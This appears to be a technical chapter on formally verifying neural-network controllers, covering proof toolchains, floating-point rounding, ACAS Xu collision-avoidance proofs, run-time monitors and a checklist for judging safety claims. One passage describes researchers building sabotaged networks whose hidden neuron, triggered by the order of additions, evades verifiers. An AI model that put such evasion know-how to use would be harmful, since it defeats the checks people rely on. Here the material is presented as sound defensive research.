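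*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with switches in systems that do have neural controllers. When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues draw a box around it. They use a new certificate and, if necessary, a new controller inside the box, and keep the old ones outside it. The system can cross the border in both directions, so there are two handovers to check. Lv and colleagues require slightly more than the handover condition: they also limit how much the certificate's value can rise at each crossing.

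They tested this on four small benchmarks. Repairing the system for the first new obstacle took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes, and most later repairs took less than a minute and a half. Retraining everything took 19 to 25 minutes for the first obstacle on three of the benchmarks, and otherwise failed to finish within two hours. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers had lost 16% of their reward on average. On two benchmarks, the repair failed when they shrank the box to 60% of its usual size.

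### Safety without progress

A safe sequence of controllers may never finish. In the example with two intervals, a cautious designer could leave controller 1 aiming for 3 and allow the switch only when x is between 4 and 6. Every run would then be safe, but a run that starts at 2 would never reach the second stage. Similarly, the smallest network that Mandal and colleagues simulated stayed within the speed limit in all 4,000 runs but docked in only 10% of them.

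Proving that a stage ends therefore takes a separate argument, such as the fixed decrease in V. Ivanov and colleagues instead set a deadline and count it as a violation if the car hasn't reached the exit region by then, which lets them use a tool that can check only safety properties. Lv and colleagues' certificates prove only avoidance, so they don't rule out a system that moves in and out of the repaired box forever.

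Even if every stage ends, the whole task may never end, because two stages could keep handing over to each other. The docking chain prevents this by numbering its stages and always handing over to a stage with a lower number.

Progress can also be lost at a switch, because the two controllers may have different certificates. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) limits this loss by requiring the new certificate's value to be at most a constant times the old one's. Suppose the constant is 2 and each controller lowers its own certificate by 20% per step. With four steps between switches, the value falls from one switch to the next, because 2 × 0.8⁴ is about 0.82. With three steps the factor is about 1.02, so the value could grow, even though each controller would bring the system to rest if it ran alone.

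## Checking the proof and the arithmetic behind it

Many guarantees for learned controllers combine results from several programs. For the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues used a pen-and-paper argument to connect the KeYmaera X proof of the control rule to Mosaic's check of the networks. If one program had worked in metres and the other in scaled units, both could still have reported success, and the conclusion would have been wrong.

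### One specification for every tool

Daggitt and colleagues designed Vehicle to remove this risk. The engineer writes the network specification once, in a small language, and Vehicle translates it into three forms:

1. a loss function, which trains the network in PyTorch;
2. queries for the network verifier Marabou;
3. definitions for a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof), which can be Agda, Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra.

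Mistakes in the loss function don't invalidate the proof, because a badly trained network fails verification. But the other two translations must mean the same thing.

Earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside proof assistants supported only three kinds of operation and scaled badly, while PyTorch has about 3,500 kinds and a network may have millions of parameters. Vehicle instead leaves the network out of the proof assistant. It declares an unknown function called "controller" and adds the assumption that this function meets the specification. In Rocq and Imandra this assumption is an axiom. In Isabelle it's a stated condition of every theorem that uses it, so readers can see it. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou verified, which lets it detect later changes to the file. The Isabelle and Imandra versions don't have this check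 yet.

If Marabou wrongly reports success, the proof assistant will derive the safety theorem from a false assumption. A mistranslation by Vehicle can have the same effect. Daggitt and colleagues consider this unlikely because the language is small, and they prove on paper that the translation preserves meaning. But their proof assumes that Vehicle's type checker is correct, and it doesn't cover the last step, in which Vehicle turns an intermediate language into text for each proof assistant.

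Their appendix contains what looks like an error at this last stage. The Agda file scales the crosswind car's readings correctly, by (x + 4)/8. The Rocq file, as printed, has x + 4/8, which Rocq parses as x + 0.5. For readings within 3.25 of the centre, the correct formula gives network inputs between 0.09 and 0.91. With the printed formula, the Rocq axiom would cover inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, a range over which nobody has verified the network. The safety proof uses only the axiom, not the details of the scaling, so it works with either formula, and Rocq would not catch the missing brackets. They may be just a slip in the printed listing.

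### The drug-dosing proof

The larger example of Daggitt and colleagues is the device that doses vancomycin. Their model treats the body as a single, well-mixed compartment. After one dose D, the concentration at time t is

D·ka / (V(ka − ke)) × (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka is the rate at which the blood absorbs the drug, ke is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration rises until time ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and falls from then on. Contributions from separate doses add up.

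The network specification requires the current concentration plus the peak concentration from the new dose to stay within the limit. With the values in the exported Rocq file (ka = 4.5, ke = 3.5, V = 10 and a limit of 30), the concentration from a dose D peaks at about 0.0415·D. If the current concentration is 20, the network may therefore give a dose of at most about 240.

The proof is an induction over doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose. All the earlier doses are past their peaks, so from now on they contribute no more than they do at this moment. The new dose contributes at most its peak. By the network specification, the sum of these two amounts is within the limit, so the concentration stays within it until the following dose, when the same argument applies again. The doses have to be further apart than the time to the peak because otherwise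 an earlier dose could still be rising, and the current concentration could understate what the earlier doses will contribute later.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. It holds for any distinct positive rates, but the network check covers only particular values, so a patient with other rates needs a new run of the Marabou verifier. Marabou can't handle exponentials, so the specification uses fractions on either side of them, such as 0.4149 and 0.415, and the Rocq proof shows that the true value lies in between.

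The verified network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Daggitt and colleagues trained it to show that a network can meet the specification, so it isn't evidence of good dosing. The theorem only rules out an overdose, and a device that never gave the drug would satisfy it. The example values are also easy because the drug hardly accumulates. With doses 2 units of time apart, less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next one arrives.

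In this case too, the printed statements don't quite fit together. To suit the verifier, the exported file splits the specification in two. The network has to meet the original condition up to 99% of the limit, and above that the dose only has to be smaller than 0.001. The file also requires every dose to be greater than zero, but the theorem needs a dose that adds nothing when the concentration is exactly 30. The excess is at most 0.00004, which is clinically negligible, but the theorem doesn't follow unless the software rounds such tiny doses down to zero.

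The command printed in the main text contains another discrepancy, which would matter more to a patient. It sets ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, the reverse of the exported file. With the printed values, the predicted peak is about 0.0323·D. If a network only just met the limit of 30 under those values, the peak could reach nearly 39 in a patient with the exported values. This is probably a typing error in the paper, because Vehicle stores the parameter values with the verification result to prevent such mix-ups.

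### Real numbers and computer numbers

These proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Computing 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right therefore gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

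The order of additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so that the computed range contains the network's exact real-number output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this range may not contain the deployed network's output.

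They then built networks to exploit the difference. They took an ordinary network that recognises handwritten digits and inserted a neuron that adds up constants, for example 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In this order the sum is 512. If 2²⁴ comes first, 32-bit arithmetic loses every 1 and the sum is 0. The change in the sum triggers a hidden part of the network that makes it give wrong answers, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

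One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in more than one set-up. One was β-CROWN, part of the verifier that leads the annual competition.

| What triggers the wrong answers | Environments in which it did | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
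| Number format | 1 of 2 formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The last trigger never fired in their tests, but a possible order of additions sets it off, so a verifier said to cover every deployment should have found it.

Someone has to build these networks as sabotage, because training alone is very unlikely to produce a neuron that adds and subtracts 2²⁴. The threat is realistic if a controller comes from an outside supplier who knows what hardware it will run on.

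Ordinary rounding affects honest networks too, but we can usually bound it. When a computer adds n terms in the 32-bit format, in any order, the error is at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the terms' sizes).

For a neuron with 64 terms whose sizes add up to 10, the allowance is about 0.00004. Later layers can magnify the error, so the allowance has to pass through them too. If the total for the crosswind car's network came to 0.001, a verifier could prove a bound of 1.249 instead of 1.25, and the car's safety proof would cover the rounded computation. For the neuron with 512 ones, the same formula gives an allowance of about 1,000, which would expose the sabotage. The estimate is crude, but it avoids a search for the worst order of additions, which Szász and colleagues suspect is intractable in general.

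The allowance matters most when a bound holds only narrowly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce. One remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, usually C code, because the standard file format for networks doesn't record enough detail about the arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates that bound how sensitive a network is to its inputs.

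Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval propagation is reliable if it follows the same order of additions, number format and rounding rules as the deployed network, though they offer no new verifier. This requires a computer that always adds in the same order. *TAO* (2025) describes tools that work out the order a given system uses, and libraries that make results reproducible but run somewhat slower and take some extra engineering. Another option is whole-number (fixed-point) arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't matter unless a sum overflows. I expect these remedies to be practical for most of the controllers in this field, because a small controller on a single embedded processor is a much easier case than a large network on a graphics processor.

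### Verifiers that output a proof

A verifier can also be wrong. Users would not have to trust Marabou as much if it produced a proof that a simpler program could check.

The two-neuron network from the chapter on verification provides an example of such a proof. The claim is that its error never exceeds 0.2 for x between −1 and 1. After splitting at 0, the error on the right half is 0.1x. Suppose it were greater than 0.2 there. Multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.1 gives 0.1x ≤ 0.1, which contradicts 0.1x > 0.2. The proof for this case consists of the split and the multiplier 0.1. A checker has to confirm that the cases cover all inputs and that each set of multipliers leads to a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

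The same kind of proof works for larger ReLU networks but has far more cases. Daggitt and colleagues point to work on verifiers that produce proofs, and to a checker that Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built and verified in Imandra in 2025. They haven't yet connected Vehicle to either. Such a proof could replace the assumption about the network in Isabelle if Isabelle also had a description of the network. The theorem would still be about real-number arithmetic.

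### Control theory in Lean

The system-level part of a proof needs theorems from control theory, and until recently each project had to formalise its own. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents an open-source library for the proof assistant Lean. The library's two main results so far are a Lyapunov theorem and the small-gain theorem.

The Lyapunov theorem allows the target to be a set of states. The Lyapunov function V must be continuous and never rise along any path, but it can stay constant. If the states where V is below some positive level form a closed and bounded set, then the system stays as close to the target as we like, provided it starts close enough. The state needn't move continuously, so the theorem also covers systems that jump, such as a plant that switches between controllers.

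The small-gain theorem generalizes the calculation for two coupled controllers by bounding the size of a whole signal instead of each state. Textbooks usually assume that the loop's equations have exactly one solution for every input. Doll and Shames don't need this assumption, because they prove the bound for every solution that exists.

Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small program, has checked every step, so a certificate that came from a numerical solver no longer depends on the solver's rounding. But the kernel doesn't check whether a definition means what its author intended. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) gives the example of division, which Lean defines for all real numbers by setting y/0 to 0. This could mislead an engineer who defined a safe pair of plants by the condition g₁g₂ < 1, with g₁ = c₁/(1 − a₁). If a₁ is 1,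 the first plant has no tendency to recover, and a steady push can move it without limit. In Lean, however, g₁ would be 0 and the pair would meet the definition. The definition has to require a₁ < 1 explicitly.

By formalising a lemma from a standard textbook on system identification, Mejari and colleagues also found that its proof swaps the order of an infinite double sum without justification. The result holds with probability 1 for the random noise the book assumes, but not for every possible noise sequence, although the lemma's statement suggests it does.

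Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which makes it easy to spot an unfinished proof or an added assumption. A similar command in Rocq would show Vehicle's axioms about the network. Vehicle supports four proof assistants, but Lean isn't one of them, so anyone who uses these libraries for a learned controller must supply the network's bound in some other way.

### Proofs written by language models

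The main objection to proof assistants used to be the amount of expert work they required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work on the verified C compiler CompCert at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Language models have changed this very quickly.

Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes a proof that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Claude wrote all the proof code, with human guidance. Experts had earlier spent several months on a proof for a closely related stage, and Claude used that proof as a template, so comparing the two efforts somewhat overstates the model's ability.

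Later projects had much less help. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, had Claude formalise a recent result in financial mathematics, a field Traytel admits to knowing almost nothing about. The formalisation took three weeks and over 100,000 lines of Isabelle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

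Software verification is closer to what a controller needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). None of these projects involves a learned controller, but a system proof of 1,200 lines is tiny by comparison. I think the effort of writing such proofs will soon stop being a serious reason to do without them.

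The model's mistakes don't matter if the checker rejects invalid steps, as *Prediction* (2025) argued before most of these results. People still have to check the statement being proved. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A new controller has no standard statement to compare with. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

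Even a correct statement has a limited scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the library proofs cover 239 specified entry points, assume inputs under 64 megabytes, and use a model of the processor and operating system. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified compression program with random inputs and found a memory error outside the proof's scope, in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

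### What each tool chain asks one to trust

All of these tool chains also depend on the plant model and on the stated assumptions about sensors, disturbances and starting states.

| Tool chain | Link between network and system | What else one has to trust | Covers rounding in the deployed network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X and Mosaic (Teuber and colleagues) | An argument on paper | Both tools and the solvers they call | No |
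| Vehicle with Agda or Rocq | An assumption, with a fingerprint of the network file | Marabou, Vehicle's translation and the proof assistant | No |
| Vehicle with Isabelle or Imandra | An assumption, without a fingerprint | The same, and that the engineer deploys the verified file | No |
| Isabelle with a proof from the verifier (proposed) | A proof that Isabelle checks | Isabelle and its description of the network | No |
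| One network verifier for plant, controller and certificate | None needed | The verifier and the translation of the plant into a network | No |
| Lean control library | A bound that the user supplies | Lean's kernel, the definitions and the source of the bound | Only if the bound includes an allowance |
| Verification of the network's C code | A bound that the user carries over to the system proof | The code verifier, the compiler and the processor | Yes, if they follow the same arithmetic |

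## How a deployed system can depart from its proof

A safety proof shows that a system never reaches a bad state if the proof's premises hold. The tools in the last section can check that this conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true of a particular car on a particular road. If a system with a correct proof still reaches a bad state, at least one premise was false. Engineers can sort these failures by premise to learn what to measure.

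| Premise | How a failure shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The property describes what people mean by safe | An accident happens in a state that the proof counts as safe | Review of the property by operators, against past accidents |
| The plant model is accurate | The next state differs from the prediction by more than the model allows | A comparison of each measured step with the model |
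| Disturbances stay within their limits | The same mismatch, but mostly in bad weather or heavy use | An independent gauge, such as a wind meter |
| Sensor errors stay within their limits | Sensors disagree, or readings jump in ways the plant can't | A reference measurement or further sensors |
| Inputs stay in the verified range | Often nothing looks wrong until the network gives a strange output | A range check before each call to the network |
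| Outputs take effect on time | Corrections overshoot and the swings grow | Time stamps on readings and actions |
| The deployed network is the verified one | Outputs differ from the verified network's on the same inputs | A fingerprint of the file and a replay of stored inputs |

A wrong property is the hardest of these to notice, because the system's data look normal. The crosswind car's model treats the car as a point, so a wheel can leave the road while the proved statement remains true. Engineers often fit plant models to measurements, and Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a fitted model and the real system remains hard to quantify. Rounding on the deployed computer belongs in the last row.

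If a premise of the proof is false, the guarantee doesn't hold. An accident may still never happen, because many controllers do better than their specification requires, so a long period without accidents doesn't show that the premises are true.

### A sensor slightly worse than assumed

Suppose the crosswind car's sensor reading can be off by 0.30 instead of 0.25. This can happen even with a working sensor, for example if the software rounds each reading to the nearest tenth, which adds an error of up to 0.05.

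The sensor error counts three times in the car's budget, so the total is now

3 × 0.30 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.15,

and the edge of the road is at 3. A network that only just meets its specification can now steer the car off the road. Take a network whose output is always 1.24 above the ideal, and let the car start at the centre in still air.

| Step | Wind shift | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Network output |
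|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.14 | | | |

Both readings are close to the centre, and the network meets its specification each time. With errors of 0.25 in the same pattern, the car would have ended at 2.99, barely still on the road.

The weaker sensor breaks a second premise. A car at the edge of the road can now produce a reading of 3.30, but the verifier checked the network only up to 3.25. Above 3.25, the proof puts no limit on the network's output and therefore none on the car's next position. The network may still work safely there, since Daggitt and colleagues scaled its inputs for readings from −4 to 4.

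To restore the proof, the engineer has to change two numbers in the network specification. The first is the tolerance, which drops from 1.25 to 1.10 because the sensor now uses 0.90 of the budget and the wind uses 1. The second is the largest reading the specification must cover, which becomes 3 + 0.30 = 3.30. The existing network may pass the new check without retraining, because it may be much closer to the ideal than the old tolerance required.

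A sensor that always reads 0.30 too high is harmless, because the errors in the new and old readings partly cancel and together shift q by only 0.30. The car then stays within 2.55 of the centre, or within 2.85 on the second step, when the stored starting value doesn't yet contain the error. The harmful errors change sign from one reading to the next. A test that measures only the average error would miss them, because they average to zero.

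### Outputs that arrive late

The car's proof also assumes that the network's output takes effect before the car next moves. Suppose instead that every output takes effect one step late. Give the car a perfect sensor and a controller that always outputs the ideal value, and let the wind shift by 1 once and then hold steady. The car's positions are

1, 2, 1, −3, −7.

The car is off the road on the fifth step, even though the controller meets its specification exactly. Each correction is right for the state one step earlier, so the car overshoots further each time.

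Pilots' delayed responses cause a similar problem. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analyses a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, approaches. The safety guarantee no longer holds if a pilot may follow any advisory from the last three seconds. For example, a pilot flying slightly below an intruder is advised to descend but keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above it. The system now advises a climb, just as the pilot follows the old advisory and starts descending towards the intruder.

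### The collision-avoidance networks

Bak and Tran (2022) found paths to near-collisions for the ACAS Xu networks, which had passed formal checks five years earlier. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested ten properties on the 45 networks. Each network scores every advisory, and the lowest score is the best.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
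| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | all proved |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | all proved |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network gives a particular advisory throughout a particular region | 1 each | all proved |
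| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the property was too strict. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix. Retraining would also mean repeating every proof about that network.

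The proved properties are true but do little to rule out collisions. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so if they are at the same height they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so in that time it moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways, far short of the 500 feet it needs. The network can therefore satisfy property 3 and still have warned far too late. Avoiding a collision depends on the advice it gave earlier in the encounter, when a turn could still help.

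The crosswind car's specification came with a proof that any network meeting it keeps the car on the road. The ten properties had no such proof, and Katz and colleagues didn't claim one. They suggested combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

Bak and Tran supplied that analysis, and their counterexamples point to different faults. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet. The system issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, which is too late. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably require retraining. In another, a 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees.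 These angles represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause.

Later proofs do cover the closed loop, each under its own restrictions.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves safety for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X prototypes. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft move and how the pilots respond. Pilot delay caused problems that required additional penalties on advisories at run time. When sensor error was included, part of the computation took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. In many small regions of the state space, the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis couldn't rule out that the advice would keep reversing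 until the aircraft nearly collided.

Bak and Tran proved that when an aircraft using ACAS Xu flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no intruder flying a straight path at any speed can cause a near-collision. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to a version of the system that rounds the state before calling the network, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second.

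For the vertical system, the proofs by Teuber and colleagues cover two of the eight networks they analysed, and only against intruders in level flight.

A more recent approach instead guarantees that the deployed system exactly reproduces the table of advisories that the networks were meant to compress. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run a trained network on every grid point of the table and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In their best designs, the network is right for at least 97% of the entries. In use, the software checks the stored corrections first and calls the network only if it finds no correction. The combined system needs much less memory than the original table.

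This guarantee holds at the grid points, but real encounters fall between them. If the software first rounds each input to the nearest grid point, the guarantee covers every input. But the aircraft then responds to a slightly wrong state, so a proof of the closed loop has to include the rounding as sensor error, as with the crosswind car's rounded readings. An earlier version of the method, which Christensen and colleagues describe, checked whole boxes of inputs instead of points, but only at two fixed speeds and with no vertical separation.

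A network that agrees with the table may also fail to avoid collisions, because the table itself may be unsafe. The table came from an optimization that weighs risks against unnecessary alerts, and Teuber and colleagues mention earlier work that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe.

### When the sensor is a camera

An engineer can test a distance sensor and state its largest error. If a car instead finds its position from camera images, a second network has to interpret them, and that network's errors depend on rain, low sun and worn road markings. A verifier can't prove an error limit for every image that might occur.

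Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a partial solution for a car that must stop at red lights. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the camera network reports red. A second contract covers the network, but only near images whose correct label is known. To find these regions, the method groups similar training images with the same label. A verifier then checks that the network gives this label to every input within a certain distance of the group's centre.

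The camera system is an example, and the reported results are for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. The method started from about 2.7 million labelled inputs and proved guarantees for 177 input regions. In 125 of them, the network always gives the expected advisory. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular wrong advisories.

Such a proof shows that the network's answer is constant within a region. To conclude that the answer is also correct, one must assume that every input close to a training image of a red light also shows a red light. This is plausible in a small region, but small regions cover very little of what a camera can record. The contract does not apply outside them, so the proposal also needs run-time guards.

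The alternative is to measure the camera network's errors on test images and use the result as the sensor bound, but the car's proof then relies on an estimate.

### Every case, or most cases

The crosswind theorem covers every sequence of winds and sensor errors within its limits, however unlikely. A bound estimated from samples is weaker and involves two probabilities. As with simulated runs, if 1,000 random test images produce no error above 0.25, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such images would produce one. The 0.3% limits how often the bound may fail, and the 95% allows for an unlucky choice of test images.

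At ten images a second, the car processes 36,000 images an hour, and 0.3% of these is 108. To keep the chance of any excessive error in that hour below 1%, we'd need a failure rate below about one in 3.6 million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes around 11 million independent test images with no failures.

Even then, the result applies only if the car meets the same kinds of scene in the same proportions as in the test, and the controller can change those proportions. For example, the camera network might err only when the car is in a narrow strip of the road that supplied 0.1% of the test images. If the controller tends to hold the car in that strip, most images on a real journey will come from there. A barrier certificate that meets its conditions on 99.9% of randomly chosen states has the same problem, because the closed loop may spend its time in the remaining 0.1%.

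Samari and colleagues distinguish statistical guarantees from two other ways of drawing conclusions from data. One uses a limit on how abruptly the system can change between sampled states, and the other uses a known structure, such as monotonicity. Both can cover every case, but only if the limit or structure holds for the real system. If engineers estimate the limit from the same samples, the guarantee is partly statistical.

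A guarantee can also depend on probabilities assumed in the model. The adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues limits the chance of an accident over a whole run, provided the sensor noise has the assumed distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. The bounds are calculated rather than estimated from samples, but they depend on the assumed distribution of encounters.

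That paper also shows why properties need to be stated correctly. It tests property 2 but describes a violation as "clear of conflict" being the best advisory, whereas Katz and colleagues define a violation as "clear of conflict" being the worst, since it ought to be the best when the intruder is distant and slow. The difference may be a slip in the description or a different sign convention, but a precise probability would be useless if it were for the wrong event.

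### Changed tasks and real hardware

A rigorous bound can also be too wide to help. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly a simulated racing drone through gates. The drone passed 26 of 30 gates on combinations of track and gate size absent from its training. The theory also guarantees, under several assumptions, that the drone stays within a tube around the planned path. The tube's width depends on the network's training error, the difference between old and new tasks, sensor noise and unmodelled motion.

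The tube was too wide for the gates, even after a refinement reduced one factor in the calculation by about five orders of magnitude. Mitra and colleagues therefore use it to diagnose problems and don't present it as a guarantee that the drone will pass through them.

The theory assumes that track and gate size affect the drone's actions nearly independently, which engineers can test before deployment. The measured discrepancy from this assumption averaged 0.45 on training tasks and 1.08 on new ones. When the two factors were deliberately made to interact, the discrepancy grew and the share of gates passed fell from 87% to 37%. The drone was also flown from simulated camera images, in a study the paper calls preliminary.

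Safe behaviour may be harder to carry over to new tasks than the ability to do the task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained networks to imitate two kinds of teacher in simulated quadcopter flight. One kind only flew to the target, while the other also avoided risky regions or coped with disturbances. The networks learned to imitate both about equally well on the training tasks, but imitated the safe kind much less accurately on new targets. For a simple class of linear systems, Slutzky and colleagues prove that the best controller can change much more sharply from task to task when it also has to withstand disturbances. Verifying a network for some destinations therefore gives an engineer little reason to assume it is equally safe for others.

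Real hardware can violate premises that hold in every simulation. In Pan and colleagues' quadrotor flights, the quadrotor came too close to the obstacle 0.06% of the time even with the filter designed for the worst case. If the theory behind the filter is correct, some premise failed in those moments, perhaps the assumed limit on the wind's effect or the assumption that the filter responds continuously. A log of measured accelerations and computing times could help identify which one failed.

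### Monitoring the assumptions

A run-time monitor checks whether the proof's assumptions still hold. ModelPlex derives tests of the controller's actions from a proof, and it also checks the plant. Teuber and colleagues say its purpose is to ensure that both the controller and the plant match the proof's assumptions in practice.

For the crosswind car, a plant monitor needs only three successive readings and the network's output. Compute

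newest reading − 2 × middle reading + oldest reading − output at the middle reading.

In the model, the positions and the output cancel, leaving the latest wind shift and the errors in the three readings. The wind contributes at most 1 and the errors at most 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 1. A result above 2 or below −2 therefore proves that at least one premise is false, though it doesn't show which.

This monitor never raises a false alarm, but its alarm can come too late. In the example with late outputs, the monitored value first exceeds its limit on the fourth step, when the car is at −3. The car is moving so fast that it will be at −7 one step later, and any new correction would also arrive late. In the example with the weaker sensor, the first value is −0.9, which looks normal. The next is 1.9 plus the third reading's error, which may trigger an alarm, but by then the car is off the road.

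An alarm helps only if a fallback can keep the system safe starting from any state in which the alarm may first sound. This is the handover condition for switching controllers, but here the fallback must also not rely on the premise that has just failed.

The car has a suitable fallback for a weak sensor, the formula −2 × new reading + old reading. It uses none of the network's tolerance, so it can handle sensor errors of up to two thirds of a unit. But it must take over while q, the position the car is heading for, is still within 2 of the centre. In the weak-sensor example, q reaches 2.14 after the network's second output, when the car is only 0.64 from the centre, so the software would have to detect the bad reading before using that output.

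Adding a second sensor of the same quality isn't enough. Two healthy sensors can differ by 0.5, so the alarm has to allow that much. If the second sensor is off by 0.25 in the same direction as a faulty first one, the first can be off by 0.75 without triggering the alarm. Three such errors add up to 2.25, more than the 2 units left after allowing for wind. With three sensors, the software can use the middle reading. If at most one sensor is faulty, the middle reading is always within 0.25 of the true position, because it is either a healthy reading or lies between two healthy ones. The original proof then still applies, without depending on an alarm going off in time.

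Some systems have a fallback that is nearly always available. The drug-dosing device, for example, can withhold a dose. Doing so can't cause an overdose, so a warning that a patient's age or temperature is outside the verified range is useful as long as it comes before the next dose. Withholding treatment may harm the patient in other ways, so the device also has to call a doctor.

The train's proof assumes that its fallback, braking, delivers a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, which stops the train from 20 metres per second in 200 metres. If the brakes deliver only 0.8 and the train starts braking with exactly 200 metres left, it will pass the limit at about 9 metres per second, even though a monitor can detect the weak brakes almost at once. The operator has to test the brakes earlier in the journey, while there is still room to stop with weaker ones.

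## Judging a claimed guarantee

A regulator, insurer or customer usually can't test the system and has to judge it from documents. The phrase "provably safe" doesn't specify what the proof rules out, in which model, or under which assumptions. Reviewers can find out by asking the following eight questions in order.

| Question | Acceptable answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly never happens? | "The car's centre never gets within 1 metre of the edge of the road" | "The car drives safely" |
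| 2. Which model is the proof about? | Equations, the order of events and the time step, with a measured error that the proof allows for | "A high-fidelity simulator" |
| 3. What does the proof assume? | A list with a number for each limit, and a measurement or run-time check behind each number | "Normal operating conditions" |
| 4. Which states and inputs does it cover? | Every state in a stated region that the system provably never leaves | "99.9% of the states we sampled" |
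| 5. For how long does it hold? | For all time, by an inductive invariant; or for 20 seconds, after which the machine stops | A 20-second proof for a machine that runs all day |
| 6. How do the proofs of the parts combine? | A named rule, with evidence that its conditions hold | "We verified every component" |
| 7. Which tools have to be right? | A list of tools, a certificate that an independent checker accepts, and an allowance for rounding | "Our verifier returned 'safe'" |
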